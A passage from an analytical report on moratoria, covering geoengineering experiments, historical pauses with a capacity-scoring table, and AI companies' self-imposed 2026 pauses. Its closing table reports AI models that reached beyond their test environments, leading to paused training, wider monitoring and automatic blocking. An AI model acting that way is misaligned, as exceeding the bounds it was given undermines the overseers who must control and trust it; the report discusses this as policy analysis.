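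SCoPEx lasted longer. Scientists at Harvard University proposed it in 2014 to measure how particles behave in the stratosphere. A steerable balloon would release a plume and then fly back through it. Harvard set up an independent committee in 2019. DSG's *Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) Advisory Committee Final Report* describes the committee's task as advising whether the experiment should go ahead and on what conditions, considering scientific quality, risk and public engagement.

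The team planned a first flight from Kiruna, in northern Sweden, for June 2021 to test the equipment without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous people of the region, and Swedish environmental groups objected that nobody had consulted them. In March 2021 the state-owned Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, withdrew. The committee also advised waiting for public engagement in Sweden, and the balloon never flew. In *An Update on SCoPEx*, Harvard's announcement of March 2024, Shaw and Stock say that the researchers had suspended work by August 2023 and that their leader, Frank Keutsch, was no longer pursuing the experiment.

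Harvard called the committee "a valuable model" for future experiments in its announcement. But some people on both sides concluded either that a small experiment cannot survive so much governance or that governance cannot make it acceptable. Talati, who co-chaired the committee, rejects both conclusions. In *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* (Jinnah, Talati and colleagues, 2024), members of the committee argue that standard procedures, set up in advance, can reduce the tension. The experiment is poor evidence either way, because the launch company withdrew before the committee finished its review.

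The cancellations of SPICE and SCoPEx were not a moratorium. A project leader ended SPICE, a contractor ended SCoPEx, and nobody said what would have to change before a similar test could go ahead. Much the same happened in 2024 in Alameda, California, where University of Washington scientists began spraying sea salt from a retired aircraft carrier to study cloud brightening. The city council stopped them within weeks. It had not known about the experiment beforehand, and its own consultants had found no measurable risk to health.

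### Balloons and bans

In April 2022 the American entrepreneur Luke Iseman released two balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Baja California, Mexico, without asking anyone. Iseman then founded a company, Make Sunsets, to sell "cooling credits" for such launches. In January 2023 Mexico's environment ministry announced that it would prohibit solar geoengineering experiments, citing the 2010 decision. Make Sunsets moved its launches to the United States. By December 2026 it had 13 months of cash left, according to Kloosterman (2026), in *What happened to Make Sunsets?*

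Governments could not agree on even modest steps at the UN Environment Assembly. In 2019 Switzerland and some other countries proposed that the UN assess geoengineering, but the United States and Saudi Arabia opposed the proposal. In 2024 Switzerland proposed an expert group on solar geoengineering. African and some other developing countries wanted a clearer statement against using the technology, other countries resisted, and Switzerland withdrew its proposal.

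In January 2022, a group of academics who had lost patience with conditional pauses proposed an international non-use agreement. Governments would agree not to fund the development of solar geoengineering, allow outdoor experiments, grant patents or deploy the technology. Hundreds of researchers signed, and African environment ministers later endorsed the idea of non-use. The proposal has no end condition, so it amounts to a ban. Its aim is clear, unlike that of many earlier proposals. By 2016, Herzog and Parson had found 18 proposals for a geoengineering moratorium, most with no explanation of what good the moratorium would do or how.

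The European Commission's chief scientific advisers came closer to proposing a true moratorium in December 2024. In non-binding advice, they recommended that the EU suspend deployment and large outdoor experiments, allow small experiments under the right conditions, and reassess the evidence every five to ten years.

American states went furthest in legislating against solar geoengineering. Tennessee banned it in 2024, Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025, and SRM360 counts more than 30 states whose governments have considered a ban. Many of the bills confuse it with cloud seeding, a decades-old way of encouraging rain, or with the conspiracy theory that aircraft trails contain secret chemicals. The state laws are legally binding, unlike the 2010 decision. But legislators learn little about restraining an ongoing activity by banning one that isn't taking place, and the laws don't specify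 what evidence would justify lifting the bans.

### Public money and private companies

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds risky research, now runs the largest public programme. ARIA's *Exploring Climate Cooling* describes the £56.8 million programme, which includes five outdoor experiments. One thickens Arctic sea ice by pumping seawater onto it in winter, two spray seawater to brighten clouds, and one puts an electric charge on a patch of fog the size of a football field. The fifth will carry milligrams of mineral dust into the stratosphere and bring all of it back.

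ARIA's *Programme oversight + governance* bars experiments from releasing toxic material and requires their effects to disappear within 24 hours or be fully reversible. Researchers must publish an independent environmental and legal assessment and consult local people, and ARIA says it will put an experiment on hold if local support is insufficient. An independent committee then makes a recommendation to ARIA's chief executive, who decides and must explain any departure from it. Committee members may criticise such a departure in public.

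By mid-2026, only the ice experiment had gone through the whole procedure. In December 2025, ARIA's Oversight Committee (2025) recommended approval provided the team followed the law, including Indigenous rights, and kept consulting nearby communities. The chief executive replied nine days later in ARIA's *Re-thickening Arctic Sea Ice (RASi) outdoor experiment series* (2025), and work began in Nunavut, Canada, in January. It was an easy first case because the researchers put nothing in the air and were continuing earlier work there. The harder cases come later, as the fog team hopes to begin its outdoor experiments in the winter of 2027 and cloud brightening in Britain will not start before 2028.

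The cancelled tests shaped much of the procedure. Talati sits on the committee with Jack Stilgoe, who wrote a book about SPICE. ARIA makes its teams sign a pledge to publish their data and let other researchers use their patents for free, which addresses much of the problem that ended SPICE. *Exploring Climate Cooling* (Symes, 2026) reports that Matthew Watson, who led SPICE, now flies ARIA-funded drones through volcanic plumes. British officials and researchers therefore learned from failure, although they took more than a decade to try again.

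Private developers do not have to follow any of this. Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company, is developing its own reflective particle. The newsletter *Solar Geoengineering in 2025* reports that the company raised $60 million in 2025, had lobbied Congress, planned controlled airborne tests for April 2026 and hoped to see deployment by 2030. *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (Young, 2026) puts its total funding at $75 million and says the company wants governments as customers. In 2025, SRM360 could not establish whether Stardust had already tested anything outdoors.

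Geoengineering has gained both funding and respectability. Geoengineering Monitor's *Geoengineering the stratosphere*, written by opponents, says that funding for the field nearly tripled in 2025. In O'Callaghan's *'It's extremely controversial'* (2026), the climate scientist Jessica Wan says the subject had been "pretty taboo for a long time". In October 2026, more than 250 people attended a three-day meeting in Reykjavik. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reported that they were still deeply divided over money, governance and deployment.

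### Did the cancellations help less accountable actors?

Many researchers say that opponents left testing to unaccountable people by stopping open experiments. The record of atmospheric tests seems to support this claim.

| Test | Material | Outside review beforehand? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPICE, 2012 | About 150 litres of water | Yes | Cancelled |
| SCoPEx, 2021 | None on the first flight, later up to 2 kg of chalk dust | Yes, though unfinished | Cancelled |
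| SATAN, a small British project, 2022 | About 400 g of sulphur dioxide | No | Went ahead |
| Make Sunsets, from 2022 | Small balloon loads of sulphur dioxide | No | Went ahead |
| Alameda, 2024 | Sea salt | Not by the city | Stopped within weeks |

The public heard about SATAN's release only afterwards, from a journalist. Anyone watching would have learned that it is safer not to ask. That lesson is bad for restraint, because if a pause stops only those who announce their plans, the next group learns to keep quiet, and then nobody can see who is complying.

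It is less clear that the cancellations caused the private activity. Unaccountable releases came first. The iron went into the sea off Haida Gwaii nine years before the Swedish flight was cancelled, and a Russian team had released particles in the lower atmosphere between 2008 and 2010. A balloon of sulphur dioxide costs so little that Iseman could probably have launched one whatever Harvard did. The return of public research did not drive private investors away either, since Stardust raised its $60 million about five months after ARIA announced its projects. Some investors may even have taken Britain's programme as a sign that governments would one day buy the technology.

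Opponents reply that the norm against geoengineering has worked, because activity is still tiny. SRM360 found only nine outdoor activities since 2008, several of which hardly count, and SATAN released less than half a kilogram of material, when a useful programme would need millions of tonnes. Activity is indeed tiny, but by Downs and colleagues' measure the norm gets credit only for preventing what people would otherwise have done. No government was ready to deploy anything in those years. Deployment would need a fleet of specialised aircraft and years of flights that other countries could see, and the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a Harvard researcher's finding that rogue actors are unlikely to seize control of the Earth's temperature. Much of the restraint may therefore be due to the difficulty of deployment.

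The norm seems to have reduced research. The scientists behind SCoPEx badly wanted to fly it and had built the equipment, but they gave up. The norm may also have restrained potential buyers, which matters more than restraining balloon launches, because a company like Stardust cannot alter the climate unless a government pays for it. So the researchers' claim is probably right about secrecy but overstated about cause. The cancellations did not create the private developers, but when those developers arrived, there was no publicly approved experiment in the stratosphere to compare their work with.

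### The ocean and the atmosphere on the five tests

| | Ocean | Atmosphere |
|---|---|---|
| **Authority** | National permit agencies, guided by nonbinding resolutions | None internationally; some states, cities and funders can refuse |
| **Sight** | Members compare reports every year, but a large release went unreported for three months | Small releases are easy to hide, and companies need not disclose tests |
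| **Limits** | Written criteria for research; definitions of newer techniques unfinished | "Small" studies, never defined; ARIA has its own rule |
| **Reach** | Most major maritime states, though the United States has not joined the stricter treaty | Nearly universal on paper, without the United States |
| **Reuse** | Extended to four more techniques in 2023 | Mexico in 2023; ARIA's procedures |

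The rules for ocean experiments do better on most rows of the table, and the difference is clearest when scientists seek permission. In August 2025, scientists from the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution released about 65,000 litres of sodium hydroxide solution into the Gulf of Maine to test whether seawater would absorb more carbon dioxide. They had a permit from the US Environmental Protection Agency under the law that implements the London Convention. Fishing groups objected and the agency took a long time, but it was clear who had to decide and on what grounds. No authority anywhere had that responsibility for SCoPEx's proposed release of two kilograms of chalk.

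The ocean rules' advantage seems to come from the administration behind the dumping treaties, which have annual meetings, scientific groups that draft criteria between meetings, and national agencies that already issue permits. When the Haida Gwaii release exposed a weakness, members could discuss it at a meeting that was already scheduled. The biodiversity convention's members also meet regularly, but they have no agency that licenses balloons, and they declared a pause without setting up a body to run it. Binding law can't explain the difference, because the ocean rules in use are as nonbinding as the 2010 declaration, and the binding version, adopted in 2013, is still not in force.

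The ocean was also easier to regulate. Most countries already required a permit to put material in the sea, whereas few require one to release a little sulphur dioxide from a balloon. LOHAFEX's disappointing result also made iron fertilization less attractive. Scientists ran no comparable open-ocean iron experiment in the following decade, perhaps because of the rules, funders' loss of interest, or both. The exception for legitimate research therefore went almost unused for the technique it was written for.

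In 2025, members of the London Protocol noted a growing number of ocean geoengineering projects, some of them run by companies. They are still discussing whether a research permit allows anyone to profit from an experiment, which matters greatly to firms that plan to sell carbon credits. If governments refuse a well-funded company and it stops, the protocol will have passed its hardest test so far. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) reported in November that there is still no agreement on who would make decisions about geoengineering in the stratosphere. In simulated negotiations that ARIA funded, players usually gave strategic competition and national sovereignty more weight than the climate, and they often overlooked the scientists.

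## Comparative studies of many moratoria

The rules for ocean experiments left more capacity for restraint than the declaration about the atmosphere, perhaps because only the rules had a working administration behind them. One pair of cases can't show whether this pattern holds generally. Few researchers have compared more than two moratoria, and those who have mostly asked whether a pause achieved its purpose, not whether it left anyone better able to hold back later. Their cases can still help answer the second question.

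### Twelve pauses

Herzog and Parson took seven of their twelve cases from diplomacy and five from biomedical research. They left out rules that merely regulated an activity or banned it outright. They also left out moratoria that people had proposed but never adopted, which excluded the campaign for a worldwide moratorium on the death penalty and the early 2015 appeal to scientists not to make gene-edited babies. Their study therefore cannot explain why some calls for a pause succeed and others fail.

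Seven of the twelve fit one type cleanly. The pauses on recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research were for risk management, and the halt to fetal research was the only pure case of principled conflict. The other four were bargaining moratoria, over nuclear testing, Antarctic territory, drilling in the Gulf of Mexico and a kind of trade complaint. World Trade Organization rules let a country complain about conduct that breaks no rule but deprives it of a benefit it reasonably expected. In 1994 governments could not agree whether to allow such complaints over patents and other intellectual property, so they suspended these complaints for five years. By the end of 2015 they had extended the suspension repeatedly without discussing the substance of the dispute. The suspension left the dispute unsettled but allowed governments to sign the rest of the treaty.

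According to Herzog and Parson, a bargaining moratorium works by ruling out actions that tempt each party but would wreck the talks, such as draining a shared oilfield. It must be fair enough for everyone to comply. A risk-management moratorium must stop the dangerous work without stopping research into the danger, and the conditions for ending it must be strict enough for outsiders to trust the decision to resume. Principled-conflict moratoria are less useful, because delaying the conflict helps only if people calm down, grow tired of fighting or scientists find a less objectionable method, as when biologists learned to obtain stem cells without embryos. Herzog and Parson expect insiders never to support this kind.

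Their sharpest contrast is between two risk-management pauses that scientists led. They judge the recombinant DNA pause of the 1970s highly effective and the 2012 bird flu pause much less so. The recombinant DNA scientists could adapt containment methods that laboratories already used for infectious germs. The director of NIH insisted on public hearings, although many scientists were sceptical of them. NIH also chose guidelines over binding regulations, which would have been slower to issue and harder to change. The first guidelines were strict enough for NIH to relax them later. In the bird flu case, outsiders thought the controls too permissive from the start.

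This account is reasonable, but it benefits from hindsight. If a spliced bacterium had made people ill in 1978, historians might now describe Asilomar as a failure of self-regulation. The bird flu researchers were also unlucky, because the 2014 accidents that discredited their reassurances happened in other people's laboratories. Neither pause dealt with deliberate misuse. The comparison supports starting with strict rules and loosening them later, but it cannot separate the effect of a good process from the effect of a mild danger.

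*Moratoria in international politics* (2011), by Lieberman, Gray and Groom, compares the European moratorium on genetically modified crops with the moratorium on commercial whaling. Both were officially meant to postpone a decision until scientists knew more. In practice, the European moratorium eased political tension while the EU was under pressure from its own members over the environment and from the United States over trade, and the whaling moratorium served as a moral condemnation of killing whales. The stated purpose of a pause is therefore a poor guide to the work people will do during it.

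### Breaches and review boards

Cook-Deegan compared fetal research with recombinant DNA to advise the US bioethics commission on human cloning. He found no known violation of the voluntary pause of 1974–75, but researchers soon breached the guidelines that replaced it. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing several other groups to clone the rat gene for insulin. NIH's advisory committee had provisionally approved a new ring of DNA for carrying genes into bacteria. Ullrich heard of the approval by telephone and started using the ring, apparently unaware that the NIH director still had to certify it. A colleague made the same mistake with another gene.

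By early February the laboratory knew that the ring was not certified, and in March Ullrich destroyed the bacteria and began again with a ring that was approved but technically inferior. The public learned of the breach only at the end of September, from a reporter at *Science*. The experiment was probably safer than the permitted alternatives, so it did no harm, but the delay weakens the idea that breaches in this field would come to light quickly. The delay was also politically convenient, because Congress was considering strict laws that spring and Cook-Deegan thinks the news might have led to one.

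Cook-Deegan concluded that research moratoria generally work, although isolated individuals may break them. He doubted that scientists would have tolerated the recombinant DNA guidelines for long if the guidelines had been more burdensome or less flexible. The ethicist LeRoy Walters attributed the committee's authority to its practice of meeting in public, appointing experts who did not compete directly with the people under review, rotating its members and continually revising its questions. These practices allowed it to challenge even the most eminent scientist in a field, which a university's own board can find awkward when that scientist brings in much of the money.

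The early history of fetal research is more encouraging than Herzog and Parson's account of principled conflict suggests. In 1974 Congress suspended federally funded research on living fetuses and gave a new national commission four months to recommend rules. Many opponents expected a whitewash and many scientists an overreaction, but the commission found common ground once its members looked at actual experiments, and it recommended letting most of the research continue under conditions. That settlement later collapsed, largely because the review board it depended on lost its budget. Cook-Deegan advises against having one body both advise the nation and review individual proposals, because American bodies that tried to do both did at least one badly.

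### Technologies that nobody built

These studies all start from announced pauses. *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas on Verfassungsblog, covers technologies that people delayed or abandoned, whether or not they called it a moratorium. Governments considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned weapons designed to spread radioactive dust. The physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima never got past the design stage. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed the mills.

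Maas argues that these cases are easy to miss because people rarely remember dangerous weapons that nobody built. Those who do notice an abandoned project tend to assume that it would never have worked, even when its backers gave it up because of a treaty, public pressure or fear of the consequences. If Maas is right, restraint is more common than most people think.

The argument usefully corrects histories of arms races, but it is weaker evidence about coordination. Some of these delays involved no restraint. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for five thousand years, apparently because nobody thought of it. In many other cases, a single government dropped an expensive project for its own reasons, which doesn't show that rivals could have agreed to stop. Maas also collected cases in which people held back without counting those in which they went ahead, so his list doesn't show how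 common restraint is. He is cautious about AI himself, because past restraint was easier where a technology took many years to yield benefits, had no profitable uses along the way and belonged to a single institution, and AI mostly lacks these features.

Most newer comparisons address related questions. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) draws lessons from studies of geoengineering, nuclear power and trials in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, all cases where people hesitated despite a strong incentive to go ahead. Vermeer's report for RAND compares whole systems for governing a technology, including the internet and encryption. The largest recent collection of actual pauses concerns land use. *Moratorium Nation* (2026) reports that by April 2026 at least 24 local governments in Georgia and 34 in Michigan had suspended the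 building of data centres. DeKalb County in Georgia adopted a 100-day pause in July 2025 over fumes, water, noise and electricity prices. These pauses are weak models for restraint among rivals, because a county has clear authority over building permits but none over the next county. But there are dozens of them, all alike, so they offer the best chance of any group of moratoria to count, in a few years, which ones led to lasting rules.

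### Five disputes between governments

**Nuclear testing.** The first testing pause collapsed in 1961 after talks on a ban stalled, but two years later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty against tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The collapse did not stop them from trying again, although Weber's experiments suggest that people who see one failure expect another. Herzog and Parson think that pauses in testing helped by signalling cooperation and showing that governments could stop. The 1963 treaty was easier to keep than a full ban would have been because it let the parties continue testing underground, which they did for almost three decades.

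The second round of pauses went further. After a careless test leaked radiation in 1989 and a protest movement grew, the Soviet Union announced a moratorium in 1991. France and the United States soon followed. In 1996 the UN General Assembly adopted a treaty banning all nuclear explosions, but it cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it. By late 2015 three of them had not signed and five others, including the United States and China, had signed without ratifying. Nearly all nuclear powers have still refrained from testing, though North Korea tested six bombs between 2006 and 2017. Support for the norm has since weakened. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and in October 2025 President Trump said the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, though the energy secretary then said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

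**Antarctica.** Seven countries claim parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlap. In 1948 the United States proposed putting the continent under joint or United Nations administration, but only two countries supported the idea. Chile suggested freezing all claims for five to ten years, and the informal agreement of the 1950s and the treaty of 1959 both followed that approach. The treaty leaves existing claims as they were, but while it is in force no country can make a new claim or strengthen an old one by setting up a base. This removed most of the temptation to break the agreement, whereas most arrangements for restraint rely on punishing violators.

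The same countries agreed in 1976 to hold off mining while they negotiated rules for it. They finished a mining treaty in 1988, but environmental groups wanted to make the continent a "world park", and in 1989 Australia and France refused to ratify. Their refusal ended the treaty and could have started a scramble for minerals. Instead, the parties agreed on the 1991 moratorium. They held back twice, but this is a fairly easy case because Antarctica's minerals are largely unexplored. Herzog and Parson doubt that even a stricter rule would survive a valuable discovery.

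**Radioactive waste at sea.** From the 1940s to the early 1980s, countries routinely dumped radioactive waste in the ocean. The London Convention prohibited dumping the most dangerous kind in 1972, but several countries went on dumping low-level waste, which most scientists thought did little harm. Greenpeace campaigned against it, and in 1983 the convention's members adopted a voluntary moratorium until an expert panel reported. Britain planned to keep dumping but dropped the plan when its seafarers' union refused to handle the waste. The experts reached no conclusion in 1985, so the members extended the moratorium indefinitely and appointed another panel. After six years, that panel found no evidence of significant harm but also stressed the importance of protecting the sea, and both sides quoted its report.

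By then Japan and the United States had changed their minds and supported a permanent ban, which the members adopted in 1993 with five abstentions and no votes against. That year a report revealed that the Soviet Union had been dumping routinely while denying it. In October Russia openly dumped hundreds of tons more in the Sea of Japan, pointing out that it had never joined the voluntary moratorium. It dropped its plans to continue after Japan promised to help pay for a treatment plant, and it accepted the ban in 2005. Scientific evidence settled very little of the dispute. Most of the reluctant countries changed their positions because of political pressure, and Russia, the last, did so because of Japan's financial help.

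**Whaling.** Fifteen whaling nations signed the treaty that created the International Whaling Commission in 1946, after overhunting had caused most commercial stocks to collapse. Through the 1960s the commission ignored its own scientists and set catch limits too high. Countries opposed to whaling then joined, and in 1982 they had enough votes to set every commercial limit to zero from 1986. The decision called for a reassessment by 1990. When the commission's scientists reported that some stocks could support limited hunting, the majority refused to lift the moratorium until limits could be better enforced. The chairman of the scientific committee resigned, and the whaling countries were furious. Anti-whaling countries have blocked attempts to lift the moratorium ever since.

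Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993 under a formal objection, which the rules allow. Japan killed thousands of whales under an exception for research before leaving the commission in 2019 and resuming commercial whaling. *Almost Saving Whales* (2012) calls the regulation of whaling a tremendous success because almost every species is out of danger of extinction, but says the commission is in such a crisis that it might not survive. Whales are better off, but whaling countries have learned that meeting one condition for resuming may only lead to another.

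**Genetically modified crops in Europe.** A 1990 law required a risk assessment and EU approval before anyone could plant or import a new genetically modified crop in the European Union. Regulators authorised only two crops in eight years, and both met strong opposition. Distrust of the food industry had grown after the "mad cow" crisis, and protesters repeatedly wrecked field trials. A halt to new approvals began in 1999 and ended once the EU had a way to break deadlocks. Several governments kept blocking cultivation in their own countries, and in 2015 the EU gave each country the right to do so. Herzog and Parson suspect that the halt helped mainly by exhausting both sides.

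### Scoring the cases

The table below covers these disputes and the four long histories, with geoengineering divided into ocean and atmosphere. A score of 2 means the arrangement passes a test of capacity, 1 means it passes in part, and 0 means it fails. The scores measure the capacity that remains, whether or not the pause created it. The fourth column shows whether a standing body kept working on the problem, and whether that body existed before the pause or was formed after it.

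| Case | Feared risk | Type | Standing body | Authority | Sight | Limits | Reach | Reuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic claims | Real | Bargaining | After | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Nuclear testing | Real | Bargaining | After | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Radioactive dumping | Small | Mixed | Before | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Antarctic minerals | Disputed | Mixed | Before | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
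| Recombinant DNA | Small | Risk management | After | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Modified crops in the EU | Small | Mixed | Before | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Ocean fertilisation | Disputed | Risk management | Before | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Whaling | Real | Mixed | Before | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Gain-of-function research | Disputed | Risk management | None | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Cloning and heritable editing | Real | Mixed | None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
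| Atmospheric geoengineering | Disputed | Mixed | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

On **authority**, dumping and European crops score 2 because officials can refuse a permit or an approval under binding law. Most of the others score 1 because their authority is limited. The organisation behind the nuclear test ban treaty can detect a test but not stop one, the Antarctic parties need consensus, and members of the whaling commission can exempt themselves from its decisions. Recombinant DNA would have scored 2 in 1990, before the national committee lost its power to review trials.

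**Sight** is best where the activity is hard to hide or others can inspect it. Nuclear explosions shake the ground, the Antarctic Treaty lets parties inspect one another's stations, and whaling fleets attract campaigners. European law requires companies to label and trace genetically modified crops. Dumping scores 1 on sight because the Soviet Union concealed its dumping for years.

The **limits** score covers both what is prohibited and the conditions for ending the pause. Nuclear testing loses a point because of a dispute over whether very small experiments are allowed. Whaling loses one because the majority kept the moratorium after its scientists had found that some hunting would be sustainable. For dumping, the members made a scientific assessment the condition for ending the pause, then stopped relying on it. European governments said which rules they were waiting for, but the EU denies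 that it paused at all.

The dumping moratorium gets the top score for **reach** because Britain, France, Japan and finally Russia came to accept it. The Antarctic minerals case scores only 1 because no outsider has yet had much reason to mine there. The atmospheric case also gets a 1, which is generous, for a declaration that nominally covers nearly every country.

Four cases score 2 for **reuse**. Governments paused nuclear testing again in the 1990s, the Antarctic parties used their treaty system to deal with mining, the members of the dumping treaties addressed ocean fertilisation, and the recombinant DNA committee addressed gene therapy. Whaling and European crops score 0 because the parties have not since coordinated restraint in a new dispute.

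Some of these judgements could easily differ by a point. European crops also score higher than their place in this report's opening grid suggests, mostly because the EU already had an approval system before the halt.

### What goes with capacity

| How the cases divide | Average score |
|---|---|
| Risk real (4 cases), small (3), disputed (4) | 6.5, 7.0, 4.8 out of 10 |
| Bargaining (2), risk management (3), mixed (6) | 8.5, 5.7, 5.3 out of 10 |
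| Legal force from the start (2), none at first (9) | 5.5, 6.1 out of 10 |
| Sight good (5), partial (4), poor (2), with sight left out of the score | 5.0, 5.3, 3.0 out of 8 |
| Standing body (8), none (3) | 7.0, 3.3 out of 10 |
| Standing body (8), none (3), with authority left out of the score | 5.8, 2.7 out of 8 |

Moratoria on risks that proved small did no worse than moratoria on risks that proved real. Those on risks still in dispute did worse than both, but much of that difference comes from whether anyone kept working on the problem. Among the eight cases with a standing body, the averages are 7.3 for real risks, 7.0 for small ones and 6.5 for disputed ones. This makes sense because people can end or extend a pause with little formal organization once evidence settles the risk, but while the risk is disputed, somebody has to keep deciding what to allow.

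Legal force at the start made no visible difference. Only the pauses on whaling and European crops were legally binding from the start, and in both cases a bloc of governments imposed the pause on others who never accepted it. The Antarctic freeze began as a gentlemen's agreement, and the pauses on dumping and recombinant DNA were voluntary at first. Law may still matter later, since the four cases in which governments turned a voluntary pause into a treaty that took effect (nuclear testing, dumping and the two Antarctic ones) average 8.0. But governments sign treaties when they are already willing to hold back, so the treaty may be more a sign of capacity than a cause of it.

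Monitoring is one of the five tests, so a fair comparison has to exclude it from the total score. Without it, cases with good and partial monitoring score about the same, and only the two with poor monitoring score lower. This link between monitoring and the score is weaker than the repeated game would predict. One reason may be that everybody could see Norway and Japan hunting whales, but the other members had no effective response.

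Bargaining moratoria score highest. States that know what they want can tell whether a deal serves them, and outsiders can easily see a territorial claim or a nuclear explosion. But the table has only two such cases, so this result is fragile. Herzog and Parson's other two bargaining cases would probably score about 6 for the drilling pause and 7 for the trade complaints, mostly because the acts are public and the terms fairly clear. Including them would reduce the average to about 7.5.

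The clearest difference is between cases with a standing body and those without. A body with powers almost automatically scores on authority, so the last row leaves that test out, and a large gap remains. A standing body is not enough, because the whaling commission has had money, scientists and regular meetings for decades. Principled opposition was strong over both whaling and dumping, yet dumping scores three points higher. The dumping countries had somewhere else to put their waste, and Japan helped Russia pay for it, while nobody offered the whalers anything comparable.

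### Changing the scores

With only eleven cases, one or two judgements can change the averages substantially. Leaving out the freeze on Antarctic claims, on the grounds that its danger was diplomatic rather than physical, lowers the average for real risks from 6.5 to 5.7, well below the average for small risks. Counting heritable editing as disputed instead, because people disagree about its morality as well as its safety, raises the average for real risks to 7.3, above the average for small risks. The table therefore cannot show whether real dangers or false alarms leave more capacity, because the answer depends on how a single case is treated.

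If a major power resumes nuclear explosions, the nuclear testing case might lose a point each for reach and reuse. The two bargaining cases in the table would then average 7.5, still the highest of the three types but only one point above the average for other cases with a standing body.

The gap for standing bodies survives more changes.

| Change | With a standing body | Without |
|---|---|---|
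| None | 7.0 | 3.3 |
| Count gain-of-function research as having one | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| Drop the highest and lowest cases | 6.7 | 4.0 |
| Give heritable editing an extra point each for reach and reuse | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Drop Antarctic minerals and ocean fertilisation, which involve the same parties as other cases | 7.2 | 3.3 |

To close the gap, a reader would have to give the three cases without a standing body 11 more points in total, which would more than double their combined score.

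The age of the cases is a more serious problem than the scoring. The seven cases that began before 2000 average 7.1, and the four that belong mainly to this century average 4.0. That gap is nearly as large as the one between cases with and without a standing body. Older arrangements have had more time to grow, and historians may have forgotten the old pauses that left nothing. All seven older cases in the table have a standing body, so we cannot tell from them whether age or the body explains the higher scores. Ocean fertilisation is the only recent case with a standing body, and it scores 6, while the other three score 4, 4 and 2. Fetal research, which is not in the table, was an old pause that left no lasting body. It would score perhaps 2, since the review board disappeared and nobody could track the private clinics. Both comparisons favour standing bodies, but each rests on a single case.

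The scoring may also be biased. Anyone who knows that a case ended with a respected institution will tend to rate that case's limits and reach more generously. Independent scorers who did not know the hypothesis would give a better test, but no one has tried this yet.

Even if standing bodies build capacity, pauses may not create them. In five of the eight cases with a standing body, the body predated the pause. The London Convention was eleven years old when its members suspended the dumping of low-level waste, and the whaling commission was even older when whaling was paused. Each of these pauses gave an existing body something to do, but probably got more help from that body than it gave.

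That leaves three cases in which the body was created after the moratorium. The link to a pause is strongest for the recombinant DNA committee, which NIH created in response to the letter announcing the pause. The organisation that monitors nuclear tests was created in 1996, after two rounds of moratoria, but its creation also depended on the end of the Cold War. In Antarctica, nobody can say how much the informal freeze contributed to the treaty.

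## What AI companies' own pauses have shown so far

AI companies have paused parts of their own work several times, usually for days or weeks. No standing body organised these pauses, and it is too early to know what lasting effects they will have. But observers can already record what triggered each pause, what stopped and for how long, who had to comply, who could check that they did, and what remained afterwards.

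### The pause that nobody took

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable and should include all the main developers, who would use the time to write shared safety rules with outside experts. If the developers did not quickly agree to pause, governments should impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people eventually signed.

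No laboratory paused in response to the letter, and no government imposed a pause. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, announced a new AI company four months after the letter. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April 2023 that the company was not yet training GPT-5. A short pause might therefore have disrupted OpenAI's plans very little, but the company did not promise one.

The 2023 letter had a clearer scope and length than many moratoria that people did observe, but most of its signatories were asking somebody else to stop. The biologists who wrote the 1974 letter were putting off their own experiments.

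Anthropic's chief executive gives another reason for the failure in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He thinks a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks of later ones. This view is convenient for someone who did not pause, but it fits Herzog and Parson's emphasis on the work done during a moratorium. But the letter also asked for shared rules and outside auditors. Developers could have started on those in 2023, and they still lacked them when they began to pause in 2026.

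### The pauses of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment to halt development if its models outpaced its safety procedures, as Shapero (2026) reported in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*. The company reasoned that if it paused while less careful rivals went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". That fear fits an assurance game, in which a company would hold back if it trusted its rivals to do the same, but a company that simply wanted to race could give the same explanation.

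Over the next ten months Anthropic and OpenAI paused anyway. Each pause in the table bound only the company that declared it.

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Outside check | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, April** | Faulty training tasks | Changes to the tasks used in training | About a month | None known | A stricter review process |
| **OpenAI, July–August** | Models had reached beyond their test environments; a new model might be dangerous | Some training of the latest models | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Outside groups studied the incident | Wider monitoring and a rule for stopping |
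| **Anthropic, July–August** | Models had reached beyond their test environments | Riskier training tasks and some security tests | Several weeks | A review of the incidents | Automatic blocking and rules for outside testers |
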